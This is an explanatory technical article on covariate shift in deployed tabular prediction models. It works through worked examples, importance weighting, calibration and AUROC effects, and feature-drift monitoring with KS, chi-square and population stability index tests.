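# Covariate shift in deployed tabular prediction models

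## What covariate shift is and how it arises

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a prediction model's inputs while the relationship between those inputs and the outcome stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that the name refers to a shift in the distribution of the covariates, the statistical term for input variables, or features. Suppose a hospital trains a model on past patients to predict who will be readmitted within thirty days, and then begins to admit more elderly people. An 80-year-old with heart failure has the same risk of readmission as before, but there are more such patients. If the model always predicted poorly for them, its average performance falls.

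Tabular prediction models work on tables in which each row represents, for example, a patient, a loan application or a machine part. Most columns hold the row's features, written x, and one further column holds the label y that the model has to predict. The source data are the labelled rows on which developers trained and validated the model. The target data are the rows that arrive in deployment, often without labels at first because nobody knows yet who will be readmitted or who will default. The distribution p(x) describes how common each combination of feature values is, and p(y|x), the label relationship, gives the probability of each label given the features.

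Most tabular prediction uses gradient-boosted trees or tabular foundation models. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Tree ensembles long dominated tabular prediction and remain strong baselines, as *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) notes. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that takes labelled rows as context and predicts new rows in a single pass, without training on the labelled ones. These models now frequently rival or surpass boosted trees, according to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), and they are developing quickly; *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a release from September 2026. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every model it covered lost performance when the distribution shifted, with gaps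 from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift.

### Three ways for a table to change

Take an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, one feature (whether a blood marker is raised) and one label (whether the patient has the disease).

| Situation | Patients with raised marker | Disease if raised | Disease if normal | Disease overall | Raised among the sick | Raised among the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
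| Source data | 200 | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 50% | 12.5% | 35% | 86% | 46% |
| Label shift | 350 | 86% | 46% | 60% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 80% | 12.5% | 26% | 62% | 5% |

In a clinic that uses a model to predict disease (y) from patient features (x), covariate shift occurs if local doctors start to refer people because their marker is raised. This changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so a patient with a raised marker still has a 50% chance of disease. An outbreak produces label shift. The share of sick patients triples, so p(y) changes, but p(x|y), the distribution of features among the sick and among the healthy, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which happens if the clinic adopts a wider case definition and counts more of the patients with a raised marker as ill.

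Raised markers become more common under both covariate shift and label shift, so someone who monitors only the features cannot tell which has occurred. The old predictions are still right for each patient in the covariate row, but they are badly wrong in the label row, where a patient with a normal marker now has a 46% chance of disease. In the concept row, the distribution of the features does not change.

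Researchers have defined covariate shift in different ways. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The definition used above, with p(y|x) unchanged, is in the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues that grew out of a 2006 conference workshop. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the definitions in circulation in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). They found that Shimodaira's wording mentions only the density of x, and that one later paper had defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most authors exclude. Their definition of concept shift, for problems where the features cause the label, requires p(x) to stay fixed. The wider usage of concept shift, which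 includes any change in p(y|x), suits deployed models better because both distributions can easily change at once.

### From source errors to target errors

A model serves two groups of patients, A and B. It is wrong for 10% of patients in group A and 30% of those in group B. The source patients are 90% A and 10% B, so the developers measured an error rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The target patients are half A and half B, so their error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The error rate is two thirds higher even though the model and p(y|x) are the same.

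The developers could have worked out the 20% without a single target label. Write f for the model and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss on one row, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk R is the average loss. With subscripts S for source and T for target, the target risk is

R_T(f) = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over all values of x and y (for continuous features an integral takes its place). If the label relationship is unchanged, p_S(y|x) can replace p_T(y|x). Then multiply and divide by p_S(x):

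R_T(f) = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y|x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x), and what surrounds it is an average over the source data. So

R_T(f) = E_S[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ].

Lemberger and Panico (2020) derive the identity in the same way in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. The identity is useful because it requires labels only from the source and only features from the target, which enter through w(x).

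In the two-group example, the weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 for group A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for group B. The weighted source error is 0.9 × 0.556 × 10% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 5% + 15% = 20%, which matches the target error. Counting the rows in each group is enough to calculate these weights, but with two hundred columns they have to be estimated, which is much harder.

Each step of the derivation requires a condition. Replacing p_T(y|x) with p_S(y|x) requires the relationship between features and label to be the same in the source and target. Suppose group B patients at the new hospital arrive later in their illness, no column records the delay, and the model errs on 40% of them instead of 30%. The true target error is now 25%, but the weighted source average is still 20%. More source data would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

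Dividing by p_S(x) requires overlap, meaning that every kind of row in the target must also occur in the source. If the target is 40% A, 40% B and 20% from a group C that the source never contained, the weight for C would be 0.2 divided by zero. The weighted average over the source rows is 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 16%, but the true error lies anywhere between 16% and 36%, depending on the model's error on C, and that range cannot be narrowed using the source data. Overlap is required in only one direction, so the source may contain rows that the target lacks, and these get a weight of zero.

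van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, needs the same two conditions to prove a related result about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model's prediction equals the true probability for every kind of source patient, the model stays perfectly calibrated on the target. A calibrated model can still make more errors there, if more of the target patients are hard cases.

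Overlap can also hold but be too weak for weighting to give a precise estimate. Of 1,000 source patients in the two-group example, only 100 belong to group B, and after weighting they account for half of the total weight. The loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which is the number of equally weighted rows that would give about the same precision. Here it is 360. Lemberger and Panico give a more extreme example, with one feature that is normally distributed in both source and target. The variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the target's. Below that threshold, every target value is still possible in the source, but the estimate may depend on a few very large weights.

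### Where the new mix comes from

The cause of covariate shift that theorists study most is selective sampling, in which some process determines which rows enter the source data. If the probability of selection depends only on x, it cancels out of p(y|x), and the result is covariate shift. Amos Storkey stresses in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that when selection also depends on y, the relationship between features and labels is distorted in the source data. *TAFFY* (2026) uses this rule to create covariate shift deliberately, by picking a random point in feature space and giving each row a weight that decays with its distance from that point, regardless of its label.

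Lending decisions can cause covariate shift. A bank learns who repays only from the applicants it approved, so the source data exclude rejected applicants. If the bank based its decisions only on recorded features, p(y|x) is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. However, a hard cut-off on a credit score leaves no source data for applicants on the rejected side, so there is no overlap in that region. If loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, p(y|x) among approved applicants may differ from that among all applicants.

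In medicine, covariate shift usually arises when a model is used at a new site. Even hospitals that apply the same inclusion criteria mostly differ in their patients' demographics, risk factors and severity of disease, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) calls such differences "the rule rather than the exception". Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, give the example of the Wells score, a rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that its developers built on hospital outpatients. Among patients whom the score placed at low risk, 3% had a thrombosis in the original setting, compared with 12% in primary care. Riley and colleagues attribute the rise to differences in how suspected cases were selected and defined. Covariate shift could explain some of it, since a low-risk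 group pools patients with different risks and the mix may have changed, but it is doubtful that covariate shift explains the whole fourfold rise.

A new customer channel can shift the covariates much as a new site does. A lender's phone app, for example, may bring in younger applicants than its branches did. Covariates can also shift without anyone making a decision. Populations age, respiratory patients fill hospital wards in winter, and summer heat pushes machines into temperature ranges that a spring training set barely covered. Habits change too. Storkey imagines a smoking ban that changes how much people smoke but not the five-year risk of lung cancer for a person with given habits.

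A change in how a feature is measured differs from covariate shift, although the two look similar on a dashboard. If a new assay reads 10% higher for the same blood, the distribution of recorded values, p(x), shifts. But p(y|x) changes too, because a recorded value of 50 now describes a patient who would have scored about 45 before.

### Why causal direction matters

The target features alone cannot show that p(y|x) stayed fixed. Before labels arrive, the best argument that it did is usually causal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each value of the cause occurs. When the features cause the label, p(y|x) is that mechanism, so a change in p(x) gives no reason to expect a change in p(y|x). Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be much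 the same across species whose genomes differ.

Turn the arrow round and the argument protects p(x|y) instead. A disease causes symptoms, and the symptoms of influenza are roughly the same in January and July. The probability that a feverish patient has influenza is not, because by Bayes' rule

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

and p(y) has changed. That is label shift. van Amsterdam maps the two directions onto two clinical tasks. Prognosis mostly predicts effects from causes, as when a model uses age and diabetes to predict a cardiovascular event within ten years; a move from general practice to a diabetes clinic is then plausibly a covariate shift. Diagnosis mostly infers a cause from its effects, as when a model looks for a stroke on a brain scan, and a move to a specialist stroke centre changes how many patients have had one.

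He also tested the idea on published validations of cardiovascular models. AUROC, the usual measure of how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones, depends only on p(x|y), so under pure label shift it should not change between sites. Relative changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This difference is in the predicted direction, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and he concedes that it may be too crude to treat diagnosis as prediction from effects and prognosis as prediction from causes.

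Real tables often contain both causes and effects of the label. A diagnostic model may include age, a cause of the disease, and temperature, an effect of it. For such mixtures, *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that covariate shift requires that the change of setting does not act directly on the effect features. A feature may also be neither cause nor effect. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking produces both, and van Amsterdam points out that if smoking habits change, neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) stays the same. People can also disagree about the causal direction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list card fraud as a problem in which the features cause the label, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally argue that the thief's intention causes the behaviour.

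Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems where the features cause the label, but the identity does not need that restriction. If a clinic selects patients purely by recorded symptoms, p(y|x) stays the same even though the disease causes the symptoms. Causal direction affects how plausible the assumption is, but finding out how often it holds in practice requires labelled target data. Even when p(y|x) is fixed, the fitted model may still need correction. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that training on finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where source rows are dense and poorly where the target rows lie. Shimodaira addressed the related problem of a misspecified model, whose form cannot express the true relationship between features and label, and proposed weighting the source rows when fitting it.

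### What clinicians call it

Clinical researchers were dealing with the same problem under the name "case mix", though the term is broader than covariate shift. Riley and colleagues use it to cover the distribution of the predictors, other characteristics of patients and setting such as treatment received, and how common the outcome is. A difference in case mix can therefore be a covariate shift, a label shift or some of each. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) separates the effect of case mix on a model's ranking ability from the effect of incorrect regression coefficients, which is close to the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift.

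Some clinical authors use the term "covariate shift" more loosely than machine-learning researchers do. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, apply it to any difference in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) stays fixed. Their reason comes from their own research on sleep apnoea, in which they compared patients referred to sleep clinics with the general population. Even after they matched people from the general population to the clinic patients on every measured characteristic, predictions did not perform equally well in the two groups, because the records do not contain everything that leads a doctor to refer someone. Under the machine-learning definition this is concept shift, and the weights in the identity above would not correct for it. Readers of clinical papers therefore have to check whether "covariate shift" implies a fixed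 p(y|x) or means only that the patients are different.

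## How changed features lower performance

A model's performance can fall under covariate shift for four main reasons. The target may contain more of the rows the model already predicted badly. The model may be too simple, so its fit is a compromise suited to the source mix. The source may have had few examples of rows that are common in the target. Or the target may include feature values outside the source range, so the model has to extrapolate. Some metrics also change even when every prediction is right. A large change in the features sometimes has no effect on performance.

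### More of the rows that were already hard

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove a lemma about the accuracy that a fixed model loses between source and target. (PFNs, or prior-fitted networks, are the family of tabular foundation models that includes TabPFN and TabICL.) When p(y|x) stays the same, the lemma becomes

target error − source error = E_S[ (w(x) − 1) ℓ(f(x), y) ],

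where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Rows with a weight above 1 are more common in the target, and they raise the error only if the model gets them wrong. Since the weights average 1 over the source, the right-hand side equals the covariance between weight and loss. In the earlier example of groups A and B, group A contributes −4 points and group B +12, which gives the rise of 8 points.

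A row can have a high average loss for two reasons. Write p for p(1|x), the true probability of a positive label. With squared loss,

E[ (f(x) − y)² | x ] = p(1 − p) + (f(x) − p)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (f(x) − p)² measures how far the model is from the true probability. For patients with a 50% risk, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for patients with a 5% risk. If a hospital admits more patients with a 50% risk, its average loss will therefore rise however good its model is. Retraining on the same features can reduce only (f(x) − p)².

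### A model fitted to the source mix

Suppose diabetes and kidney disease each raise a patient's risk of readmission by 10 percentage points alone, but by 40 together. The developers use least squares to fit an additive model, which adds a fixed amount for each condition and cannot represent the extra risk of having both. The table shows the model's predictions when trained on unlimited data.

| Patients | True risk | Source share | Target share | Prediction, fitted to source | Prediction, fitted to target |
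|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 20% | 40% | 10% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| Diabetes only | 30% | 25% | 25% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Kidney disease only | 30% | 25% | 25% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Both conditions | 60% | 10% | 40% | 50.2% | 57.6% |

The model fitted to the source underestimates the risk of patients with both conditions by almost 10 points. They make up only a tenth of the source, so the fit is less accurate for them in order to be more accurate for the other patients. In the target they make up 40% of patients, and the root-mean-square error of the predicted risks rises from 4.4 to 6.8 points. Refitting to the target mix brings this error back to 4.4 points, but the model is then least accurate for patients with neither condition. If the true risks were additive, with 40% for patients with both conditions, the same model would be right for every mix. Wan and colleagues likewise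 warn that covariate shift is particularly concerning when the features relate to the outcome through a nonlinear function.

Flexible models avoid much of this problem, but they also have built-in biases. TabPFN approximates Bayesian inference, with a prior defined by the roughly 130 million synthetic datasets on which its developers pretrained it. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave version 2 of the model a linear problem with 100 features, all with a true coefficient of 1. It did substantially worse than ordinary least squares and did not improve with more data. They suspect that such problems are rare in the pretraining data, but they could not check because the data are proprietary. Their experiment involved no shift, but if this kind of error varies from row to row, a new mix of rows will change its average, as in the additive model.

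### Too few examples of the rows that matter

Even a model of the right form has estimation error because it is fitted to a finite number of rows. If 900 source patients belong to one group and 100 to another, and both have a true risk of 30%, the observed rates have standard errors of 1.5 and 4.6 percentage points. The larger error matters little while the small group is a tenth of patients, but much more if that group becomes the majority.

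For a model that learns the average of each group separately, the cost has a simple formula. Let the source have n rows, let σ² be the variance of the label within each group, and write p_S(g) and p_T(g) for the shares of group g. The estimate for group g rests on about n p_S(g) rows, so its squared error averages σ² / (n p_S(g)). Averaged over the target, this becomes

(σ² / n) × Σ p_T(g) / p_S(g),

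which is σ²/n times the sum of the groups' importance weights. Without a shift, the sum is simply the number of groups. Doubling the source data halves this error, whereas it would do nothing for the additive model above.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with this kind of imbalance. Their single feature lay between 0 and 1, with five sixths of the source rows below 0.5 and five sixths of the target rows above it. The lower half therefore has a weight of 0.2 and the upper half a weight of 5. For a model that learned one average per half, the formula gives an estimation error 2.6 times as large as without the shift. They drew between 500 and 1,100 source rows from each of five curves. In four of the five settings, TabPFN without correction consistently had a lower error than a recent method designed for covariate shift. With 800 or more rows, it also matched or beat a version of that method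 that used the true curve for tuning. The curves were smooth or piecewise linear in one feature, and good prior assumptions can make up for missing rows more easily in that case than in a wide clinical table.

Safeguards against overfitting can make predictions for rare rows even worse. If every leaf of a decision tree must hold at least 200 rows, a group of 100 patients has to share a leaf with other patients, so the tree's prediction for them is biased as well as imprecise.

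### Beyond the source range

A regression tree divides the rows at thresholds and predicts the average label of the training rows in each leaf. The thresholds lie between training values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains for random forests, so any row beyond the last threshold gets the same prediction as the rows at the edge. Boosted trees have the same limitation, because a sum of trees that are all constant beyond some point is also constant there. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) calls this inability to forecast beyond the training range an important limitation of tree-based models and mentions linear functions in the leaves as one remedy.

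A cooling plant might draw 100 kW plus 2 kW for each degree of outside temperature, with source data from 10 to 30 °C. A tree whose last leaf covers 28 to 30 °C predicts about 158 kW for every hotter day. At 40 °C the plant draws 180 kW, which a linear model predicts exactly. If the plant's draw instead levels off at a maximum of 165 kW at 32.5 °C, the linear model is 15 kW too high at 40 °C, while the tree is only about 7 kW too low. The two plants behave identically up to 30 °C, so an engineer would need to know the plant's maximum, which isn't in the source data, to choose between the models.

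Linear classifiers also extrapolate. Logistic regression continues a straight line on the log-odds scale, so its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. If the predicted risk is 50% at age 70 and the log-odds rise by 0.1 a year, the predicted risk at age 90 is 88%, even if the source data contained nobody over 75.

*Progression* (2024) simulated covariate shifts well beyond the training range, and an ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario. Forests with a local linear correction fitted better. Tabular foundation models can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN version 2 up to 31 training points between −1 and 1 and tested its predictions out to ±4.5. Outside the training range, its predictions stayed near the last observed response, much like a tree's. Its 95% prediction intervals widened, and they covered 93% to 98% of new responses outside the range when the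 true relationship was a straight line. When the relationship was quadratic, they covered only 43% with 11 training points and 68% with 31.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest why the predictions of such models flatten out. A PFN compares each new row with the labelled rows in its context and gives the most similar ones the most weight. When none is similar, the weights become nearly equal and the prediction approaches a constant. The argument assumes a single attention layer and a target that shares almost nothing with the source, so it is only a rough guide to real models. Under this argument, the constant should also depend on the whole context, but Zhang and colleagues saw predictions near the last response.

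A row can be outside the source range even if each of its values appears in the source data. A source may include 25-year-olds and people with heart failure but no 25-year-old with heart failure. Wan and colleagues mention a more obvious case, in which a model developed on adults is used on children. Such targets lack overlap with the source, so no weighting of source errors can show how badly the model will perform on them.

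### Metrics that move when every prediction is right

In a hypothetical example, a model sorts patients into a low-risk and a high-risk group and correctly predicts their risks as 5% and 40%. Doctors act on every patient in the high-risk group. The table shows what happens when the mix changes from 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk patients to 40% and 60%.

| Metric | 80/20 mix | 40/60 mix |
|---|---|---|
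| Prevalence | 12% | 26% |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.718 |
| Sensitivity (share of positive cases in the high-risk stratum) | 67% | 92% |
| Specificity (share of negative cases in the low-risk stratum) | 86% | 51% |
| Mean squared error of the predictions | 0.086 | 0.163 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. When a model gives only two distinct scores, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the 80/20 mix, it is (0.667 + 0.864) / 2 = 0.765. In the 40/60 mix, it falls to (0.923 + 0.514) / 2 = 0.718 because almost half of the negative cases are in the high-risk stratum, where the model cannot separate them from positive cases.

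*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* measured drops of 0.003 to 0.060 under real shifts. The drop of 0.047 is within that range, so it is weak evidence that a model's probabilities have become wrong.

AUROC can also rise. Van Amsterdam points out that discrimination improves when patients' risks become less concentrated around 50%. This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions. A 90/10 mix of the two strata has fewer patients with a risk near 50% than the 80/20 mix, but its AUROC is only about 0.70, because most patients have the same risk and can't be ranked against each other.

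### When calibration survives

The two-stratum model stays calibrated in any mix, but many calibrated models do not. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same score of 30%, although their true risks are 10% and 50%. In a 50/50 mix, 30% of these patients have the outcome, so the score looks calibrated. If the higher-risk group grows to 80% of these patients, the observed rate becomes 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%.

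The general condition follows from averaging. Among target rows with score s, the observed rate is

E_T[ y | f(x) = s ] = E_T[ p(1|x) | f(x) = s ].

A model stays calibrated under every covariate shift within the source range exactly when its score f(x) equals the true probability p(1|x) throughout that range. If they are equal, every row with score s has true probability s, so the average for those rows is s in any mix. If some kind of row with score s has a different true probability, the model will be miscalibrated on a target made up entirely of such rows. If a shift only adds more high-scoring patients and the mix of patients at each score stays the same, the model stays calibrated even when individual scores are wrong.

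van Amsterdam's proof relies on the same condition, but he states his result more broadly, for any perfectly calibrated model. His formal definition of calibration requires only that the observed rate match the score on average, which the 30% score does in the source. The condition in the proof is much stronger, and a calibration plot cannot confirm it, because the plot also pools patients who share a score.

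The example is a covariate shift only if a recorded feature distinguishes the two groups. If none does, p(y|x) for these patients has risen from 30% to 42%, which is concept shift. The developers can repair the model using the source data if the shift is a covariate shift, but they need target labels or a new feature if it is a concept shift.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

van Amsterdam combines these properties with his causal distinction between prognosis and diagnosis. If a new case mix changes only the distribution of the causes, a prognostic model should keep its calibration while its AUROC changes, and a diagnostic model should keep its AUROC while its calibration fails.

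One simulation covers both prognosis and diagnosis. In the prognosis example, the average risk is 9% in a screening programme and 33% in general practice. A model trained on the screening data stays calibrated in general practice, but its AUROC changes. In the diagnosis example, a marker is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in healthy people and 1 in sick people, so its AUROC is about 0.76 at any prevalence. A marker value of 0.5 is equally likely in both groups, so a patient with that value has a risk equal to the prevalence, which is 20% in screening and 50% in hospital. The screening model would still predict 20% in hospital.

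On this view, a fall in a prognostic model's AUROC may not justify refitting it, but a marked change in its calibration should be investigated. Van Amsterdam also argues that if both metrics stay stable, the settings were not meaningfully different, so the model has not really been tested. This goes too far, because the two-stratum model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.765 in both an 80/20 mix and a 56/44 mix, although the share of high-risk patients more than doubles. He concedes in a footnote that one can construct cases where AUROC stays constant.

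The evidence for the scheme is also incomplete. His comparison of published validations supported the prediction about AUROC, but he could not test the prediction about calibration because the review he used contained no quantitative measures of it. He also notes that systematic reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which should not happen if only the share of sick patients changed.

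### Large changes that cost nothing

The lemma of Nguyen and colleagues also implies that the weights and losses must be uncorrelated over the source for a shift to be harmless. They always are if the model's expected loss is the same for every kind of row. If the model errs on 12% of patients in group A and 12% in group B, its error rate is 12% in any mix, even if group B grows from a tenth of all patients to nine tenths.

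A shift is also harmless if the changed feature affects neither the label nor the prediction. For example, a factory might give all its machines new serial numbers. If the serial number is unrelated to failures once the other features are known, and the model doesn't use it, the error rate stays the same as long as the other features keep their distribution. But a model that had learned a chance pattern in the old serial numbers could make new errors. And if older machines fail less predictably, an influx of them can raise the average error even if the model doesn't use the machine's age.

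Nguyen and colleagues built an artificial example with two features and two classes, then moved the inputs along the boundary between the classes. The points end up far from where they started but no closer to the boundary, so they are no harder to classify.

Harmless shifts appear to be common in real tables too. Nguyen and colleagues studied 14 shifts, seven in ordinary tabular data and the rest in encoded images or text. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Only two of the seven tabular shifts were harmful, lowering accuracy by 15.6 points on a heart disease dataset and by 83.5 points on a forest cover type dataset. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on an adult income dataset. Some of these shifts may also have changed p(y|x), so the results do not isolate the effect of the features.

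The number of features that change is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Zhang and colleagues resampled a concrete-strength dataset in two ways: one shifted all eight features, and the other shifted only the cement content, towards lower values. TabPFN's mean squared error was 2.56 when all eight features shifted and 4.95 when only the cement content did.

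## Detecting a change in the features

A team can look for covariate shift before any labels arrive by comparing the features of recent rows with those of earlier ones. It has to choose a reference sample, a window of recent rows, a test and an alarm level, and decide who responds to an alarm.

### The reference and the window

Comparing recent rows with the source data shows how far they have moved from those the model was trained on. Comparing them with last month's rows is better at exposing a sudden fault, but it can miss a slow drift. If the share of patients over 80 rises by half a percentage point every month, consecutive months differ little, but after two years the share is 12 points higher. When features are seasonal, a January window differs from a full year of source data every winter, even without lasting drift, so the previous January may be a fairer reference. If the developers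 oversampled rare outcomes for training, the reference should be the rows as they were before oversampling.

A long window can reveal smaller shifts, but it takes longer to fill. Suppose the team wants a 90% chance of noticing a change in the share of group B, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The change must then be at least 3.24 times its standard error (1.96 for the alarm level plus 1.28 for the 90%), which is

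SE = √[ p_S(1 − p_S)/n + p_T(1 − p_T)/m ],

where p_S and p_T are the shares of group B in the source and target, n is the number of reference rows and m the number in the window. With 10,000 reference rows, a rise from 10% to 50% takes only about 17 new rows to detect. A rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,500, or fifteen weeks at a clinic that sees 100 patients a week. With 1,000 reference rows, no window is long enough for the smaller rise. The source share alone has a standard error of 0.95 points, and 3.24 times that is more than 3 points. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, derives a similar limit for other measures of change and advises enlarging the reference first.

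These figures assume independent rows, so they are too optimistic when the same patients appear repeatedly.

### Testing one feature at a time

For a continuous feature such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F_S(x) − F_T(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of rows with a value of at most x. With no shift, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time. With 2,000 rows in each sample, that threshold is 0.043.

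The chi-square test suits categories. Write s_j and t_j for the observed shares of category j in the source and target, and r_j for its share in the two samples combined. The statistic is

χ² = nm/(n + m) × Σ (s_j − t_j)² / r_j.

If there is no shift, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one, as long as each expected count is at least about 5. If 2 of 20 source patients and 10 of 20 target patients belong to group B, the statistic is 7.6, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A shift as large as the one in the running example can therefore be detected with 40 rows.

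The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is insensitive to changes in the tails of a distribution. If the share of patients over 85 rises from 1% to 3% and nothing else changes, D is 0.02, and the test misses the change with 2,000 rows per sample. A chi-square test on the two categories "over 85" and "85 or under" detects it, with a statistic of about 20. An analyst who knows that the model performs poorly on very old patients should therefore give them their own category.

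*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic platform that uses both tests. The platform monitors the 126 features of a boosted-tree model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, and compares the last two weeks of data with the training data.

### The population stability index

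Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. An analyst divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (t_j − s_j) ln(t_j / s_j).

In the running example, group A falls from 90% to 50% and group B rises from 10% to 50%. PSI is (−0.4) × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88.

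By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994, and object that they are not adjusted for sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, had already pointed out that practitioners used the thresholds without considering error rates.

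PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed, because two random samples from one population rarely match exactly. When the shares are close, ln(t_j / s_j) is about (t_j − s_j) / s_j, so PSI is about Σ (t_j − s_j)² / s_j. That is nearly the chi-square statistic without its factor nm/(n + m). With B bins and no shift, therefore,

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, and confirmed it by simulation. With five bins and at least 500 rows per sample, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate between 4.9% and 5.1%. The table applies the formula to ten bins.

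| Rows in each sample | PSI exceeded 5% of the time with no shift | Chance of PSI above 0.1 with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.169 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.085 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | less than 1 in a million |
| 20,000 | 0.0017 | practically zero |

With 200 rows per sample, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance in more than a third of comparisons. Even the higher threshold of 0.25 is unreliable for very small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated windows of 50 rows against a fixed reference, using ten bins and no shift, and PSI still reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the windows. The formula predicts about 19%, so it underestimates the false alarm rate when a bin holds only about five rows.

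In large samples, by contrast, the customary rule for PSI can dismiss a shift that is too large to be chance. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) considers ten bins that each hold 10% of the rows, until one falls to 5% and another rises to 15%. The PSI is 0.055, which requires no action under the rule. But with 20,000 rows per sample, that is more than 30 times the value PSI would exceed only 5% of the time if the distribution had not changed. Such a shift could also raise the model's overall error rate by 2 percentage points, if the model errs on 5% of the rows in the shrinking bin and 45% of those in the growing one.

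An analyst who replaces the usual thresholds can drop the term 1/n from the formula only if the reference sample is so large that its share in each bin is effectively known. Ba shows that dropping the term when both samples are the same size raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% with five bins.

PSI also depends on the choice of bins. In another example from du Pisanie and Visagie, the shares of ten bins alternate between 5% and 15%, and PSI is 0.275. Merging neighbouring bins in pairs gives five bins of 20%, as in the source, and PSI drops to zero.

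An empty bin makes the logarithm in PSI undefined. Potgieter and colleagues' formula leaves out any bin without target rows, so a bin that shrinks from 10% to 1% adds 0.21 to PSI, while one that shrinks to 0% adds nothing. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* avoids this by adding a small constant to both shares inside the logarithm. In its simulations with automatically chosen bins, the ordinary PSI was defined in only 4 of 1,800 cases.

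### Setting a tolerance

Calibrating PSI to sample size controls false alarms, but with enough rows even a trivial shift becomes significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the shift exceeds a stated tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share. They take the source shares as fixed and use the statistic

m × Σ (t_j − s_j)² / s_j.

The tolerance test bases its threshold on the worst shift that stays within the tolerance. With ten equal bins, 20,000 target rows and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, all ten bins move by 2 points in the worst case, and the 5% threshold is about 900. If one bin loses a point and another gains one, the statistic is 40. An ordinary chi-square test would raise an alarm, since its threshold is 16.9, but the tolerance test would not. If two bins move by 5 points, the statistic is 1,000, and the tolerance test raises an alarm.

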